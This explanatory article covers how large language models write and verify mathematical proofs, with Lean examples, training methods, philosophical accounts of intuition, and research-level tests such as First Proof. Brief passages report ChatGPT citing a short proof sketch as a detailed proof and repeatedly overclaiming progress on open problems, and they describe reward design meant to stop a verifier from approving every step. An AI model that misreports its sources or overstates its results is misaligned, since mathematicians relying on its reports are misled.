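# Large language models and mathematical proof: intuition, verification, research practice and teaching

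## What a proof is, how a computer checks one, and how a language model writes one

A mathematical proof is an argument that establishes a statement by deriving it from definitions, axioms and earlier results. For most of history, people found proofs and other people checked them by reading. Computers now do some of both. Large language models, neural networks trained to predict text, write proofs of research-level theorems, and programs called proof assistants check proofs written in a suitable formal language. Language models can also write proofs in such a language. In June 2026, a mathematician at OpenAI announced that ChatGPT, under human direction, had written a complete formal proof of a counterexample to a conjecture of Paul Erdős about distances between points in the plane.

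### Prose proofs and formal proofs

Textbooks and journals use prose proofs, which mix ordinary sentences with symbols and express the logic through words like "therefore" and "if". No fixed rules determine which steps a writer may take, and writers leave out whatever they expect their readers to fill in, so an argument that takes a page for students may take two lines for specialists. Checking such a proof takes understanding. Asperti, Naibo and Sacerdoti Coen (2025) point out in *Thinking Machines* that a reader has to analyze each step and see that it holds, because the steps do not reduce to a fixed set of elementary ones.

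A formal proof is written entirely in symbols, each with an explicit definition or a set of axioms behind it. Each step applies one rule from a finite list, and a machine can check from the shape of the formulas alone whether the rule was applied correctly. Kurt Gödel remarked in a 1933 lecture that a person who knew no mathematics could do this checking too. Because a formal proof spells out every elementary step, it can be far too long for anyone to check by eye.

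A proof written in prose can be rigorous. David Hilbert's *Grundlagen der Geometrie*, for example, lists its axioms explicitly and argues with great care, yet its proofs are in sentences. For this reason, Asperti and colleagues prefer the term "prose proof" to the common "informal proof". But prose proofs take a lot of work to check. According to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026), mathematics has a trust bottleneck because no researcher can personally verify every result, and Lean, a proof assistant dating from 2013, addresses this problem.

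### One theorem, proved twice

A prose proof that the sum of two even natural numbers is even takes two sentences. Let a and b be even, so that a = 2s and b = 2t for some natural numbers s and t. Then a + b = 2s + 2t = 2(s + t), which is even.

Here is the same argument in Lean, adapted from *Theorem Proving in Lean 4*, the official textbook of Lean:

```lean
def IsEven (n : Nat) := ∃ k, n = 2 * k

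theorem even_plus_even (a b : Nat) (ha : IsEven a) (hb : IsEven b) :
    IsEven (a + b) := by
  obtain ⟨s, hs⟩ := ha
  obtain ⟨t, ht⟩ := hb
  exact ⟨s + t, by rw [hs, ht, Nat.mul_add]⟩
```

The first line defines a natural number n as even when there exists (∃) a natural number k with n = 2k. The prose proof used this definition without stating it. The next two lines state the theorem. They introduce natural numbers a and b, assume that both are even, and name the assumptions `ha` and `hb` so that the proof can refer to them. The claim that a + b is even comes after the colon, and `by` starts the proof.

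The first `obtain` line unpacks the assumption about a into a number s and a fact `hs`, which states that a = 2s. This corresponds to the "for some" in the prose version. The second `obtain` does the same for b. To show that a + b is even, the last line has to supply a number, here s + t, and a proof that twice this number equals a + b. The proof is a series of rewrites (`rw`) that replace a with 2s and b with 2t, then apply `Nat.mul_add`, the library's name for the distributive law. Both sides of the equation are then identical, which completes the proof. Lean rejects the file if `Nat.mul_add` is deleted, although hardly any reader of the prose proof would have missed a mention of the distributive law.

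Formal proofs do not have to follow the prose this closely. A tutorial from the Zuse Institute Berlin (ZIB, 2024) proves the same theorem with a slightly different definition, in which n is even if n = r + r for some r. It first gives a six-line proof. A search command then returns a one-line proof, equally valid but much harder to read, that uses an existing library theorem about even sums.

### The kernel, the library and the translation

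Commands such as `obtain` and `rw` are tactics, small programs that each help build a proof object. A separate program, the kernel, then checks the complete object. In Lean's underlying theory, a statement is a type, a proof is an object of that type, and checking the proof means checking that the object has the right type. For the theorem above, the object takes the two assumptions and returns a pair consisting of the number s + t and a proof of an equation. The guide *What is the kernel?* lists the operations involved, including substituting for variables and deciding whether two expressions are equal by definition. According to Lean's reference manual, the kernel only checks proof objects, so a faulty tactic can at worst produce an object that the kernel rejects. The kernel's small size also makes it easier for others to write their own and compare results. In the Lean kernel arena's *Test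 "mathlib"*, several different checkers accept a 112-million-line export of Lean's main library, the fastest in 63 seconds.

This design suits AI because users need to trust only the kernel, not the proof, as Freer and Subramanian (2026) explain in *Lean*, lecture notes from MIT. The kernel checks a proof from an unreliable source the same way it checks one from an expert. Acceptance shows only that a particular formal statement follows within the declared logic, axioms and libraries, according to *From Solvers to Research*, a survey of the field by Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026). That statement may not capture the intended theorem, which is the most common way for a Lean check to mislead.

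Most Lean proofs build on a shared library called Mathlib rather than starting from bare axioms. *Introduction to Mathlib* (Rothgang, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the library held 285,000 theorems about 135,000 definitions, many of them generated automatically. Some 770 people have contributed, and 28 maintainers decide what goes in. Mathlib is deliberately a single library, so that definitions from different branches of mathematics fit together. It is valuable for checking because people audit its definitions and statements. If "even number" or "manifold" were defined wrongly, Lean could accept a proof that doesn't show what readers think it shows. For people who only want a large stock of formal mathematics, Rothgang points to Tau Ceti, an AI-generated library that builds on Mathlib.

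Autoformalization is the use of AI to translate prose mathematics into formal statements and proofs. Jiang and colleagues classify it as a specification task, because the output must both pass Lean and preserve the source's meaning, and only the first is easy to test. Suppose a translator wrote the evenness theorem for real numbers instead of natural numbers. Every real number is twice its own half, so every real number would count as even. The kernel would accept the proof, even though the theorem had become trivial. Rothgang's list of AI formalizations nonetheless includes the Green–Tao theorem on arithmetic progressions of primes and the odd order theorem, a result in group theory with a famously long proof that a human team had formalized in 2012.

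### How a model produces a proof

Checking a formal proof is mechanical, but finding one requires a search. In 1965 John Alan Robinson published a method, resolution, that will eventually find a proof of any valid statement in first-order logic, the standard logic of "for all" and "there exists". If the statement is not valid, the search may never stop, and even if it is valid, the search can take too long to be practical. Language models help by making good guesses about what to try.

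A language model first learns to make guesses during pretraining. Developers feed it an enormous body of text and have it predict each token (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens before it. For a text with tokens x₁, x₂, …, training adjusts the network to lower the sum of −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Each term is close to zero if the model confidently predicted the right token and large if it confidently predicted a wrong one. To write, the program draws a token from the predicted probabilities, appends it and repeats. This procedure doesn't test whether the text is true, so the model produces true mathematics to the extent that it is the likely continuation.

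Developers then fine-tune the model on examples that each have a statement as input and a correct proof as the target output. Human-written Lean is scarce compared with prose, so developers generate more Lean to train on. For DeepSeek-Prover, an open model that writes Lean, the developers automatically translated competition problems into Lean, filtered the translations and generated proofs that Lean could check.

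Imitation has limits, and much of the skill of current systems comes from reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem, the attempt is scored, and training makes the token choices in high-scoring attempts more probable. Asperti and colleagues describe this in standard terms, in which the state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the reward usually arrives only at the end. The results therefore depend heavily on the scoring method. If a problem has a numerical answer, a program can compare it with the key, but a lucky guess then gets the same reward as a sound argument, and a theorem has no such answer to compare. With Lean, the reward can simply depend on whether the finished proof is accepted. Some systems get more feedback from each attempt by using Lean to identify which tactics were valid and where the first failure occurred. Others search for proofs, train on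 the ones that pass, then search again with the improved model, a cycle known as expert iteration.

Another model usually scores prose proofs, and that model itself needs training. *LeanPRM* (2026) uses Lean to help label the training examples, which pair numbered prose steps with formal proofs. A proof counts as correct only if the Lean code compiles and a reviewing model confirms that the prose steps match it. The model being trained reads a theorem and its proof steps, reasons in writing, labels each step correct or incorrect and gives an overall verdict. Its reward depends on both the share of correct steps it accepts and the share of incorrect steps it catches, so approving every step does not earn a high reward. Training took 500 updates of 64 proofs each, or about three passes over 10,264 proofs. Lean's kernel thus improves the judging of prose proofs although it checks only formal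 code, but a model still has to judge whether the prose matches that code.

Before writing out a proof, a trained model produces a long stretch of working in which it tries cases, abandons approaches and goes back over earlier steps. Asperti and colleagues trace part of this behavior to pretraining, since phrases such as "hold on a second" often come just before a correction in ordinary web text. The working is also useful because each new token depends on the text before it, so the model can use intermediate results it has written down, much as a person uses scratch paper.

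Operators can also run many attempts in parallel. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. At p = 2% and k = 100, that is about 87%. The formula overstates the chance of success because real attempts share the model's weaknesses, but the effect is still large, and developers have used many attempts per problem. In August 2024, DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 reached 63.5% on the test problems of miniF2F, a collection of competition and course-level problems, with 32 search runs of 6,400 generations each.

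Generating many attempts at a proof is of little use unless something can pick out a correct one. In Lean, the kernel does this. For proofs written in prose, a second model reads the candidates and rejects those in which it finds errors, and many systems send its objections back for another draft. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes several such arrangements. DeepSeekMath-V2 has a generator, a verifier and a "meta-verifier" that assesses the verifier's criticisms. Aletheia, a research agent from Google, cycles between a generator, a verifier and a reviser. Huang and Yang showed in 2025 that such a loop could bring publicly available models to gold-medal level without special training. However, a verifier prone to the same errors as the generator will miss them.

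At any point in an unfinished proof, Lean can display the proof state, which consists of the facts available and the goals that remain. A model can propose one tactic at a time and use the new state to choose the next, or it can write a whole proof and repair it using the error messages. Developers have added searches through Mathlib for useful lemmas, tree search over alternative tactics, and methods for splitting a hard theorem into subgoals that the system tries to prove separately.

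A model that writes proofs in prose can draw on the whole mathematical literature and produce something people can read, but whoever or whatever checks the proof can make mistakes. If the model writes in Lean instead, the proof can be checked reliably, provided that someone has stated the problem in Lean and the necessary definitions exist. Many systems now use both. DSP, a system described by Jiang and colleagues, follows a common pattern. It starts with a prose draft, turns it into a formal outline with gaps, and leaves the gaps to an automated prover. Specialized training is no longer essential. Numina-Lean-Agent gives a general-purpose coding agent access to Lean and search tools, with no training aimed at proving. De Moura (2026), who created Lean, mentions in the conference talk *Lean* that two mathematicians, Alexeev and Mixon, had ChatGPT write the Lean proof for a $1,000 prize problem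 of Paul Erdős.

### From olympiad medals to research

AI systems have improved quickly at solving contest problems. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for school students, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 together earned 28 of 42 points, the level of a silver medal, after human experts had translated the problems into formal language. In 2025 Google DeepMind and OpenAI each reached gold level with 35 points, though Asperti and colleagues that year still described model performance on tasks needing depth and precision as limited. In January 2026 Lean's news page reported that AxiomProver had solved 8 of the 12 problems of the Putnam, an American university contest, during the competition. In July a model from the Chinese company RedNote earned the first perfect IMO score by an AI, according to *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score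 at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026). By September several provers had solved all 672 problems on the Lean track of PutnamBench, a collection of past Putnam problems, according to *Numina Fuse* (2026).

Scores and solved problems do not show whether a model that finds a proof has something like a mathematician's intuition for which statements are plausible and which routes are promising, or is completing patterns from its training text. These two explanations may be compatible. It is also unclear how anyone should check proofs produced faster than people can read them, what remains for mathematicians to do once a proof exists that none of them has understood, and how students should learn to prove things when a machine will do it for them.

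## What mathematical intuition is, and whether finding a proof requires it

Mathematicians use the word "intuition" for several things, and a language model could have one of them without the others. Henri Poincaré described an episode that involved them all in *L'Invention Mathématique*. He had been working on a family of functions that he later named Fuchsian. As he stepped onto an omnibus during a geological excursion, it came to him that the transformations he had used to define these functions were identical to those of non-Euclidean geometry. He had no time to check but felt perfectly certain, and he verified the result after he got home.

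When Poincaré stepped onto the omnibus, he had a true and fruitful statement but no proof of it. Intuition as guidance means picking out such statements and the routes likely to lead to a proof. Intuition as experience is the conscious sense of seeing that a statement is true or why it is true, such as the certainty Poincaré felt. Understanding is a grasp of why a theorem holds. A person who understands a theorem can explain it, adapt its proof and say where it would fail.

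In people, the feeling of certainty and the guidance usually occur together, but either can occur without the other. Poincaré found that his feeling of certainty was sometimes mistaken yet just as vivid, especially about ideas that came to him in bed while half asleep. He also thought guidance could be unconscious, because most useless combinations of ideas never entered his mind and something must have kept them out.

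### Intuition as selection

Poincaré (1905) wrote in *Intuition and Logic in Mathematics* that mathematicians use logic to demonstrate and intuition to invent. Logic opens a thousand safe paths without showing which one reaches the goal, so a mathematician also needs a faculty for seeing "the end from afar". He compared a reader who only checks the steps of a proof to a chess spectator who knows how the pieces move and can confirm that every move is legal without understanding why the player made it.

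Poincaré did not think this faculty was reliable. Earlier mathematicians, who pictured curves as thin bands, would have found it evident that every continuous function has a derivative, which is false. He also did not think the faculty had to be visual. Charles Hermite, one of the great analysts of the time, never evoked an image in conversation. In Poincaré's account, analogy guides mathematicians like Hermite. They recognize that a new problem resembles ones already solved by a certain method, see how it differs from them, and work out how to modify the method. The resemblance may be obvious, or so deep that few people would ever notice it.

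In the essay with the omnibus story, Poincaré also proposes a mechanism. Anyone can combine known ideas, but the possible combinations are infinite and nearly all worthless, so creating mathematics means choosing the few worthwhile ones. He supposed that the unconscious mind blindly forms many combinations, and that only those that appeal to a mathematician's sense of beauty reach consciousness. His evidence was that his false inspirations would have been elegant if they had been true. Since even the unconscious could not form every combination, he added that earlier conscious work sets only certain ideas in motion.

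Poincaré concluded that no machine could do this work, because the rules behind the choice are too delicate to state and are "felt rather than formulated". His argument assumes that a machine can apply only rules that someone has written down. A language model learns to rank possible next tokens through training, without anyone writing rules for the ranking. His argument therefore doesn't rule out a network acquiring a good sieve, though whether one has done so remains open.

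In a 1945 book on the psychology of invention, the mathematician Jacques Hadamard divided discovery into four stages. The first is preparation, which is deliberate work that seems to fail. During incubation, the mathematician is not consciously working on the problem, and in illumination, the idea arrives suddenly. In the last stage, the mathematician consciously works to verify the idea and state it precisely enough for further research to build on it.

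Hadamard knew of two rival explanations that don't involve unconscious work. A rest may refresh the brain, or the mathematician may forget a false lead. He accepted that forgetting might explain discoveries made after a gap of months, but he rejected both explanations for sudden discoveries. Even a rested or open mind would still have to do new work on the problem, and Poincaré was chatting to a companion when his idea came. An operator can make a model "forget" a bad start by beginning a new attempt without the earlier working. Incubation has no obvious counterpart in models, because nothing runs between attempts. Systems that generate many candidate proofs and use a verifier to select a few are closer to Poincaré's picture, in which many ideas are produced and then filtered.

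Guidance also includes a sense that something has gone wrong. Hadamard claimed that he made many more errors than his students but corrected them all, because he sensed when his calculations did not look as they should. A machine with this ability would flag a derivation as suspect before finding the faulty line.

All of this rests on introspection by successful mathematicians. They could report which ideas came to them and in what circumstances, but they could only guess at the process that produced those ideas. The stages are therefore better evidence for how discovery feels than for how it works.

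### Seeing objects and constructing them

Kurt Gödel meant something stronger by intuition. He compared it to perception, and wrote that the axioms of set theory "force themselves upon us as being true". He applied this view to the continuum hypothesis, which states that no infinite set of real numbers is both larger than the set of whole numbers and smaller than the set of all real numbers. Mathematicians can neither prove nor refute the hypothesis from the standard axioms. Gödel held that it was still either true or false, and that they could settle it by finding new axioms.

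In his later writings, Gödel's argument did not require that mathematicians perceive a separate realm. Muñoz Pérez (2024), in *Phenomenology and independence*, quotes him as saying that the "mere psychological fact" of an intuition clear enough to produce axioms gives meaning to the question of whether a set-theoretic statement is true. Gödel also thought that new axioms keep becoming evident to anyone who reflects on what the basic terms mean, and that a machine cannot imitate this. To meet his standard, a model would have to use the meaning of "set" to propose an axiom that nobody had derived or suggested. The axiom would also have to convince people who thought it through.

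That demand mixes guidance with experience. If a proposed axiom proves fruitful, that is evidence of good guidance, whether or not anything was evident to the system that proposed it. Gödel himself relied on more ordinary judgments of plausibility. According to *Intuitions of three kinds in Gödel's views on the continuum*, he judged several consequences of the continuum hypothesis implausible, most of them asserting that very sparse yet very large sets of points exist on the line. A model could also make such judgments and, like a person, get them wrong.

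Immanuel Kant used "intuition" to mean the immediate presentation of a single object, not a hunch. In the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), he argues that nobody could work out that the angles of a triangle add up to two right angles by analyzing the concept of a triangle. He says the geometer has to construct a triangle, on paper or in imagination, extend a side, draw a parallel and see the equality in the figure.

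L. E. J. Brouwer, who founded intuitionism in the early twentieth century, dropped Kant's appeal to space but kept his appeal to time. He held that numbers come from the bare experience of one moment giving way to the next, that a mathematical object exists only once a mind has constructed it, and that a written proof only records the construction. If Brouwer was right, a model without inner experience does no mathematics, however many correct proofs it writes. Few mathematicians accept his view. In a passage that Muñoz Pérez quotes, Gödel objected that intuitionism expresses only a certain philosophical view of mathematics and does not follow from a closer look at its foundations.

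Philosophers disagree about how much experience intuition involves. Chudnoff contrasts perceptualists, who think an intuition resembles a perception, with doxasticists, who think it is closer to an inclination to believe. A model that gives "true" a much higher probability than "false" after a statement has something loosely like an inclination, but those probabilities don't establish whether the model has an experience.

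### Intuition as recognition

Psychologists who study experts have a more modest account. Herbert Simon held that intuition is "nothing more and nothing less than recognition". A cue in the situation calls up something stored in memory, which contains the answer. His evidence came largely from chess. In experiments with William Chase in the early 1970s, a master who saw a position from a real game for five seconds could put most of the pieces back. When the pieces were scattered at random, the master did hardly better than a beginner. The master had learned the configurations that occur in play and what to do about them, and had no general gift for remembering boards.

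In 2009, Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, psychologists known for opposing views on whether to trust experts, set out two conditions for trusting such recognition. The environment must have stable regularities, and the expert must have had the chance to learn them through practice and feedback. Chess players and firefighters meet these conditions, but long-range political forecasters do not. Kahneman and Klein added that a person's confidence in a judgment is a poor sign of whether it is right, as Poincaré had noticed with ideas that came to him in bed.

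This account requires less of a machine than any of the others. The machine needs a large store of learned patterns, a way to match them to new problems and enough reliable feedback, but no inner experience or contact with abstract objects. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) applies the same idea to theorem proving. It describes intuition as a vague sense of which directions are promising, and suggests that this sense might be learnable from data.

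### Understanding as the aim of proof

William Thurston, who received the Fields Medal in 1982, thought the purpose of mathematicians was to advance human understanding of mathematics, which none of these accounts covers. In his 1994 essay *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics*, he asked how they do this instead of how they prove theorems. His example was the derivative, which a student can think of as a slope, a rate of change, the best linear approximation to a function and several other things. These can be logically equivalent and still be very different ways of thinking about the derivative.

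As a young man, Thurston proved a series of strong theorems about foliations, which are ways of slicing a space into layers, and then saw other mathematicians leave the subject. He thought this was partly because his papers contained the proofs but not the background that had made them natural to him.

Thurston later wrote, in an online answer quoted in Bessis's *The fall of the theorem economy*, that the product of mathematics is "clarity and understanding", not theorems alone. *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Collas, 2026) makes the same argument about current models, treating theorems and proofs as what the work leaves behind. The philosopher Yehuda Rav made the point by imagining a machine called PYTHIAGORA that could decide any properly formulated problem, a story retold in *Mathematics in the Age of the Reproduction of Intelligence* (Enayat, 2026). Such a machine would certify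 theorems without supplying the methods, constructions and connections that people learn from proofs.

Thurston's standard is about whether people understand, so it doesn't directly test whether a machine does. People can gain understanding from a textbook, which has none, and a model could understand why a theorem holds but explain it too badly for anyone else to follow.

### From a found proof to a guide

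Mathematicians have been fairly safe in inferring that someone who proved a hard theorem has intuition and understands the theorem. Bessis says the proof of one of his own best results was straightforward. The hard part was sensing that something like it should be true and finding definitions that made it easy to express. He argues that, in the past, solving a famous conjecture guaranteed that the solver had come up with a new idea of this sort. López-Corona (2026), in *From Authorial Mathematics to Studio Mathematics*, describes the same convention in publishing, where a paper has served as evidence that its author acquired the understanding needed to write it. The inference worked because people had no other way to reach a hard proof. Whether it holds for machines depends on whether they can find hard proofs without intuition or understanding.

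In principle, finding a proof does not require intuition. A program can list all strings of symbols in order of length and check whether each one is a proof of the desired theorem. If a formal proof exists, the program will eventually reach it without ever judging one route more promising than another. Le Duc and Liberti (2025), in *Mathematics with large language models as provers and verifiers*, describe the search space as an infinite graph that grows out of the axioms, with an arrow for each application of a rule. A blind search follows these arrows without any guidance about which to try first.

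The philosopher Ned Block made a more general objection in 1981. He imagined a machine that stores every sensible conversation of a given length. Whatever a person types, the machine looks up a stored conversation that begins that way and prints the next line. It would pass any test of conversation up to that length, but any intelligence in its replies would belong to the people who compiled the conversations. Block concluded that behavior alone cannot establish intelligence, because how the behavior is produced also matters. The mathematical version would be a table of theorems and proofs, which could supply a proof of every theorem it listed without having any insight.

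The objection is logically valid, but whether it applies to actual systems depends on how large a search or lookup table they would need. Suppose a proof takes 30 steps, with 10 options at each step, and only one route works. There are then 10³⁰ routes, and a computer that tried a billion per second would need about 32 trillion years to try them all, more than 2,000 times the age of the universe. A lookup table that listed the right move for every possible position would need about 10²⁹ entries, far more than the 10¹² parameters in a trillion-parameter network.

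With a guide that picks the right option 80% of the time, the probability of getting all 30 steps right is 0.8³⁰, or about 0.0012, so about one try in 800 succeeds. The following table shows the average number of tries needed with guides of different accuracy.

| Chance of the right choice at each step | Proof of 30 steps | Proof of 60 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (blind) | 10³⁰ | 10⁶⁰ |
| 50% | about 1 billion | about 10¹⁸ |
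| 80% | about 800 | about 650,000 |
| 90% | about 24 | about 560 |

Guidance contributes much more here than repeated tries. A choice among 10 options takes about 3.3 bits of information to specify, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question, so 30 choices take about 100 bits. Eight hundred tries make up for fewer than 10 of those bits, and the guide has to supply the other 90 or so. Even a billion tries would make up for only about 30.

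Real proofs differ from this toy example in that a theorem usually has many proofs, a step rarely has as few as 10 options, and mistakes tend to come in clusters. Blind search is still impractical despite these differences. Even if a billion of the 10³⁰ routes worked, it would need 10²¹ tries on average.

The arithmetic doesn't show which part of the system guides the search. If a judge could tell after every step whether the attempt was still on a route to a proof, proposing steps would take no skill, since trying 10 options at each of 30 steps takes at most 300 trials. Lean can't fill this role, because it only checks whether a step is valid, and a valid step may lead nowhere. A second model that criticizes drafts may do some of this judging, and so may a person who tells the model which method to try or drops unpromising attempts. The claim should therefore be about the whole system, including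 any people in it.

When a system finds a long proof that it could not have looked up, then, something in the system is guiding the search. That guidance is most of what matters in Poincaré's and Simon's accounts of intuition. It does not show that the system has conscious experience, because the calculation comes out the same either way. It also does not show that the system understands the proof, since it may choose the right step each time without being able to explain why the whole argument works or identify which hypothesis the theorem could do without.

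A single success is also weaker evidence than a success rate. Le Duc and Liberti suggest, not quite seriously, that a model has something like a mathematician's flash of illumination when it hallucinates both a proof and its Lean code and the result happens to be valid. The comparison leaves out reliability, since Poincaré's flashes were usually right and would have attracted little interest if they had been right as rarely as hallucinations are.

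### Does pattern completion exclude intuition?

On the recognition account, experts rely on learned patterns, as a chess master does when judging a position from patterns learned in earlier games. The common objection that a model is only completing patterns from its training text is therefore a weak argument against its having intuition in the sense of guidance. To show that it lacks such intuition, one would have to show that it learned the wrong patterns, not just that it learned from examples.

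A language model might have learned regularities of wording, such as the phrases that tend to come before an induction, or regularities of mathematics, such as the kinds of problem for which induction on a certain quantity works. A model that relied on wording would do well on problems that resemble familiar ones, but badly when the resemblance is only superficial, and it would miss Poincaré's deeper analogies. Researchers can help distinguish the two by altering known problems and by measuring what networks represent internally. Knowing that a model predicts the next token doesn't help, because that describes the network's output and not how the network produces it.

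Training fits Kahneman and Klein's conditions for skilled intuition fairly well. Mathematics is highly regular, models get enormous amounts of practice, and proof checkers give feedback that is hard to game. But this feedback only shows whether a finished proof is valid, while guiding a search requires judging whether an unfinished proof is worth pursuing. A reward given only at the end also reinforces any detours in a successful attempt.

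In *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, the Fields medalist Timothy Gowers (2026) wrote that good mathematicians have a "nose" for whether they are making progress, which lets them rule out most possibilities without searching through them. He did not think that models had this to the same degree. When he discussed open problems with ChatGPT, it often proposed approaches that sounded promising until he thought about them carefully. It would also claim to have reduced the problem to a narrower and more precise one, but these claims stopped being encouraging when it made five of them in a row.

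Gowers gives two reasons why language models might be slow to develop a sense of which directions are promising. The first is that published proofs hide the thinking that led to them, so the training text contains few examples of good and bad directions. He admits that human mathematicians face the same shortage and learn by doing. Models can also learn by doing, through reinforcement learning, so this reason is less persuasive than his second, which is that a system that can draw on the whole literature and make thousands of attempts gains little by being selective. He proposes penalizing models in training for exploring too many dead ends.

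Gowers's explanation matches the table. On a proof of 30 steps, an 80% guide takes 800 tries and a 90% guide takes 24, a difference that a fast computer can easily make up. At 60 steps it is 650,000 tries against 560, and for longer proofs no speed makes up the difference. If people keep an advantage anywhere, Gowers expects it to be on problems with deep and heavily branching search trees. He was writing in August 2026 and expected models to catch up soon, so his observations are best read as a snapshot. They concern how good the models' guidance is, not whether the models have any.

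### Borrowed guidance

The retrieval objection is more serious. The guidance may come from the people who wrote the literature, with the model just finding it there, as Block's machine finds its replies. Castelvecchi's *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?* (2026) reported in May that systems were still mostly rehashing techniques absorbed from existing work. *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026) classes most results as counterexamples or new applications of known techniques. Gowers points out that the objection is hard to rule out, because a model that produces an idea that seems to require deep thought may have done the thinking or found a similar argument by somebody who did.

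How much this weakens the evidence of guidance depends on what the model retrieved. If it retrieved the proof itself, or one that needed only its names changed, its success is no evidence of guidance. If it retrieved a method, somebody still had to see that the method applied. That is the first of Poincaré's steps in using an analogy, and he counted it as invention. Gowers reports that experts who study the models' solutions often conclude that a suitable specialist could have found them quite easily with the right small hint. This makes the achievement seem smaller, but it also suggests that the specialists had the technique and needed the hint. The question is whether the model supplied that hint by judgment or came upon it by trying many things.

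*AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) offers some indirect evidence. Language models re-proved all 465 propositions of Euclid's *Elements*, citing only what the deductive system made available, and the study compared which earlier results each proof used. Proofs from different AI runs were nearly twice as similar to one another as they were to the human proofs, and this pattern held across models and when the prompt was changed. Euclid's text is among the most reproduced in mathematics, so models that recited it should have matched it more closely. The models evidently have their own tendencies in which facts they use. The result does not show that these tendencies are good ones, and the models may share them because they trained on the same later textbooks.

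Another objection is that models only carry out searches that people have set up. *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity* (Gangloff, 2026) argues that existing systems look for objects of a type the problem statement has already fixed, such as a set with some property, a construction, or a proof of a given sentence, and that searching a given space more thoroughly will never produce a new kind of space. Alan Turing, by contrast, had to see in 1936 that a clerk mechanically following rules could be an object of mathematics before he could prove anything about computation. Évariste Galois attached to each equation a group of permutations of its roots, which changed the question instead of providing a better formula for solving equations.

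This argument gives good reason to think that models' guidance is limited in scope, but little reason to think that it doesn't exist. A doctoral student who solves a problem chosen by a supervisor also searches a space that someone else laid out, and nobody concludes that the student has no intuition. Most published mathematics would fail Gangloff's test. As he concedes, it is also hard to distinguish a new kind of object from a new combination of old ones, since every definition is built from earlier ones. He suggests distinguishing them by whether the result is long and specific, as a new counterexample tends to be, or short and able to open up results that were out of reach before, as a new concept is. That can take years to establish. He calls his position a bet, which he loses if a system proposes a new category of object that later proves valuable.

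### What would count as evidence

The most useful evidence of good guidance is success with little computation. Runge (2026), in *On AI and Progress in Mathematics*, defines a quantity that would measure this, the probability that a system proves a given theorem within a fixed amount of computation, when people know the theorem but the system's prior knowledge excludes it. A system with good guidance should keep a high probability as the amount of computation shrinks. If it stops succeeding once it can no longer make thousands of attempts, its successes depended more on repetition than on guidance. Gowers suggests taking weaker models that have been partly shielded from the literature and giving them problems designed to reveal which kinds they can solve.

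Researchers could also test a model's judgments directly. Before anyone has a proof, the model can rank several approaches or pick which of several conjectures is likely to be true, and mathematicians can score its answers once the problems are solved. Rankings no better than chance would be evidence against guidance, even in a system that solves many problems. Gowers says he would be convinced by a proof that surprised him as much as the 2016 solution of the cap-set problem, a question about how large a set of points can be without containing a certain pattern. That solution used a method unlike anything he had thought of trying.

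Almost nothing a model writes is strong evidence for or against its having experiences. Its training text contains many mathematicians' descriptions of sudden certainty, so it can produce such descriptions whether or not it feels anything, and a model trained to deny having feelings would deny them in either case. Reports would be stronger evidence if they tracked something measurable inside the network. Gangloff reviews experiments in which researchers inserted a concept into a model's internal activity and asked whether it noticed. One frontier model sometimes named the concept, but unreliably. A follow-up study found that much of the apparent ability on yes-or-no questions came from a tendency to answer yes, although some ability to locate and compare the insertions remained. People, too, confidently give wrong causes for their own behavior. Even an accurate report of an internal state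 would not show whether the system feels anything, and there is no agreed theory of consciousness to settle the question.

Understanding is easier to test, because it consists largely of abilities. After a model has proved a theorem, an examiner can ask where the argument uses each hypothesis and what goes wrong without it, then ask for a proof of a similar statement that requires a real change to the argument. López-Corona proposes similar checks for people who answer for a machine-assisted proof: they should be able to diagnose an error, work out how far its effects spread and test whether the argument transfers to a nearby case. These checks work equally well in an oral examination of the model. The most revealing test may be to remove a necessary hypothesis without telling the model. If it offers a proof of the resulting false statement as fluently as it proved the theorem, it did not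 understand its first proof.

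## Graded tests of models writing and judging proofs

The most direct test of whether a model can prove theorems is to give it statements whose proofs it cannot have seen and have experts mark what it writes. Testers began with contest problems. As late as 2025, most models failed to write sound olympiad proofs. Human experts graded their work for *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), and every model from outside Google scored under 25% on the advanced problems. A model has since earned a perfect score at the IMO, and the most informative tests now use research mathematics. The best documented is First Proof, a series of tests that mathematicians ran in February, June and October 2026.

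### Research lemmas with unpublished proofs

Models now search the literature so well that a correct answer to a research question may only show that someone had already published the answer. In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by using ten questions from their own research. They had already answered the questions, but the answers had never appeared on the internet or in a talk.

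Most of the questions come from lemmas, intermediate statements proved on the way to a larger theorem. Public systems at the time could not produce long proofs, so each answer had to fit in about five pages, and the main theorems of the same papers were out of reach. One question, from Daniel Spielman, asks whether there is a constant c such that every graph (a network of points and links) has a set containing at least a fraction cε of its points whose internal links account, in a precise algebraic sense, for at most a fraction ε of the whole graph. An expert has to read the proof, because no program can mark such a question against an answer key.

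This design makes it hard to copy an answer, but a model can still copy a method from a related paper. There was also one leak, a very short sketch of the proof for Martin Hairer's question that had been on his homepage for some time. ChatGPT found the sketch and wrongly cited it as a detailed proof.

### The first batch

The team published the ten questions in early February 2026 and released its own answers on February 13. Anyone could try them in between, with no enforced rules or formal grading. According to Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, the best public models proved only two of the ten in the team's own tests, and outside groups that linked several models together proved one more.

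Two companies did much better with their own systems. OpenAI judged at least five of its unreleased model's ten proofs likely to be correct (*Our First Proof submissions*, 2026). In *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously*, Feng, Jung and colleagues (2026) reported that Google DeepMind's research agent solved six questions. Together the systems solved eight, with only three in common.

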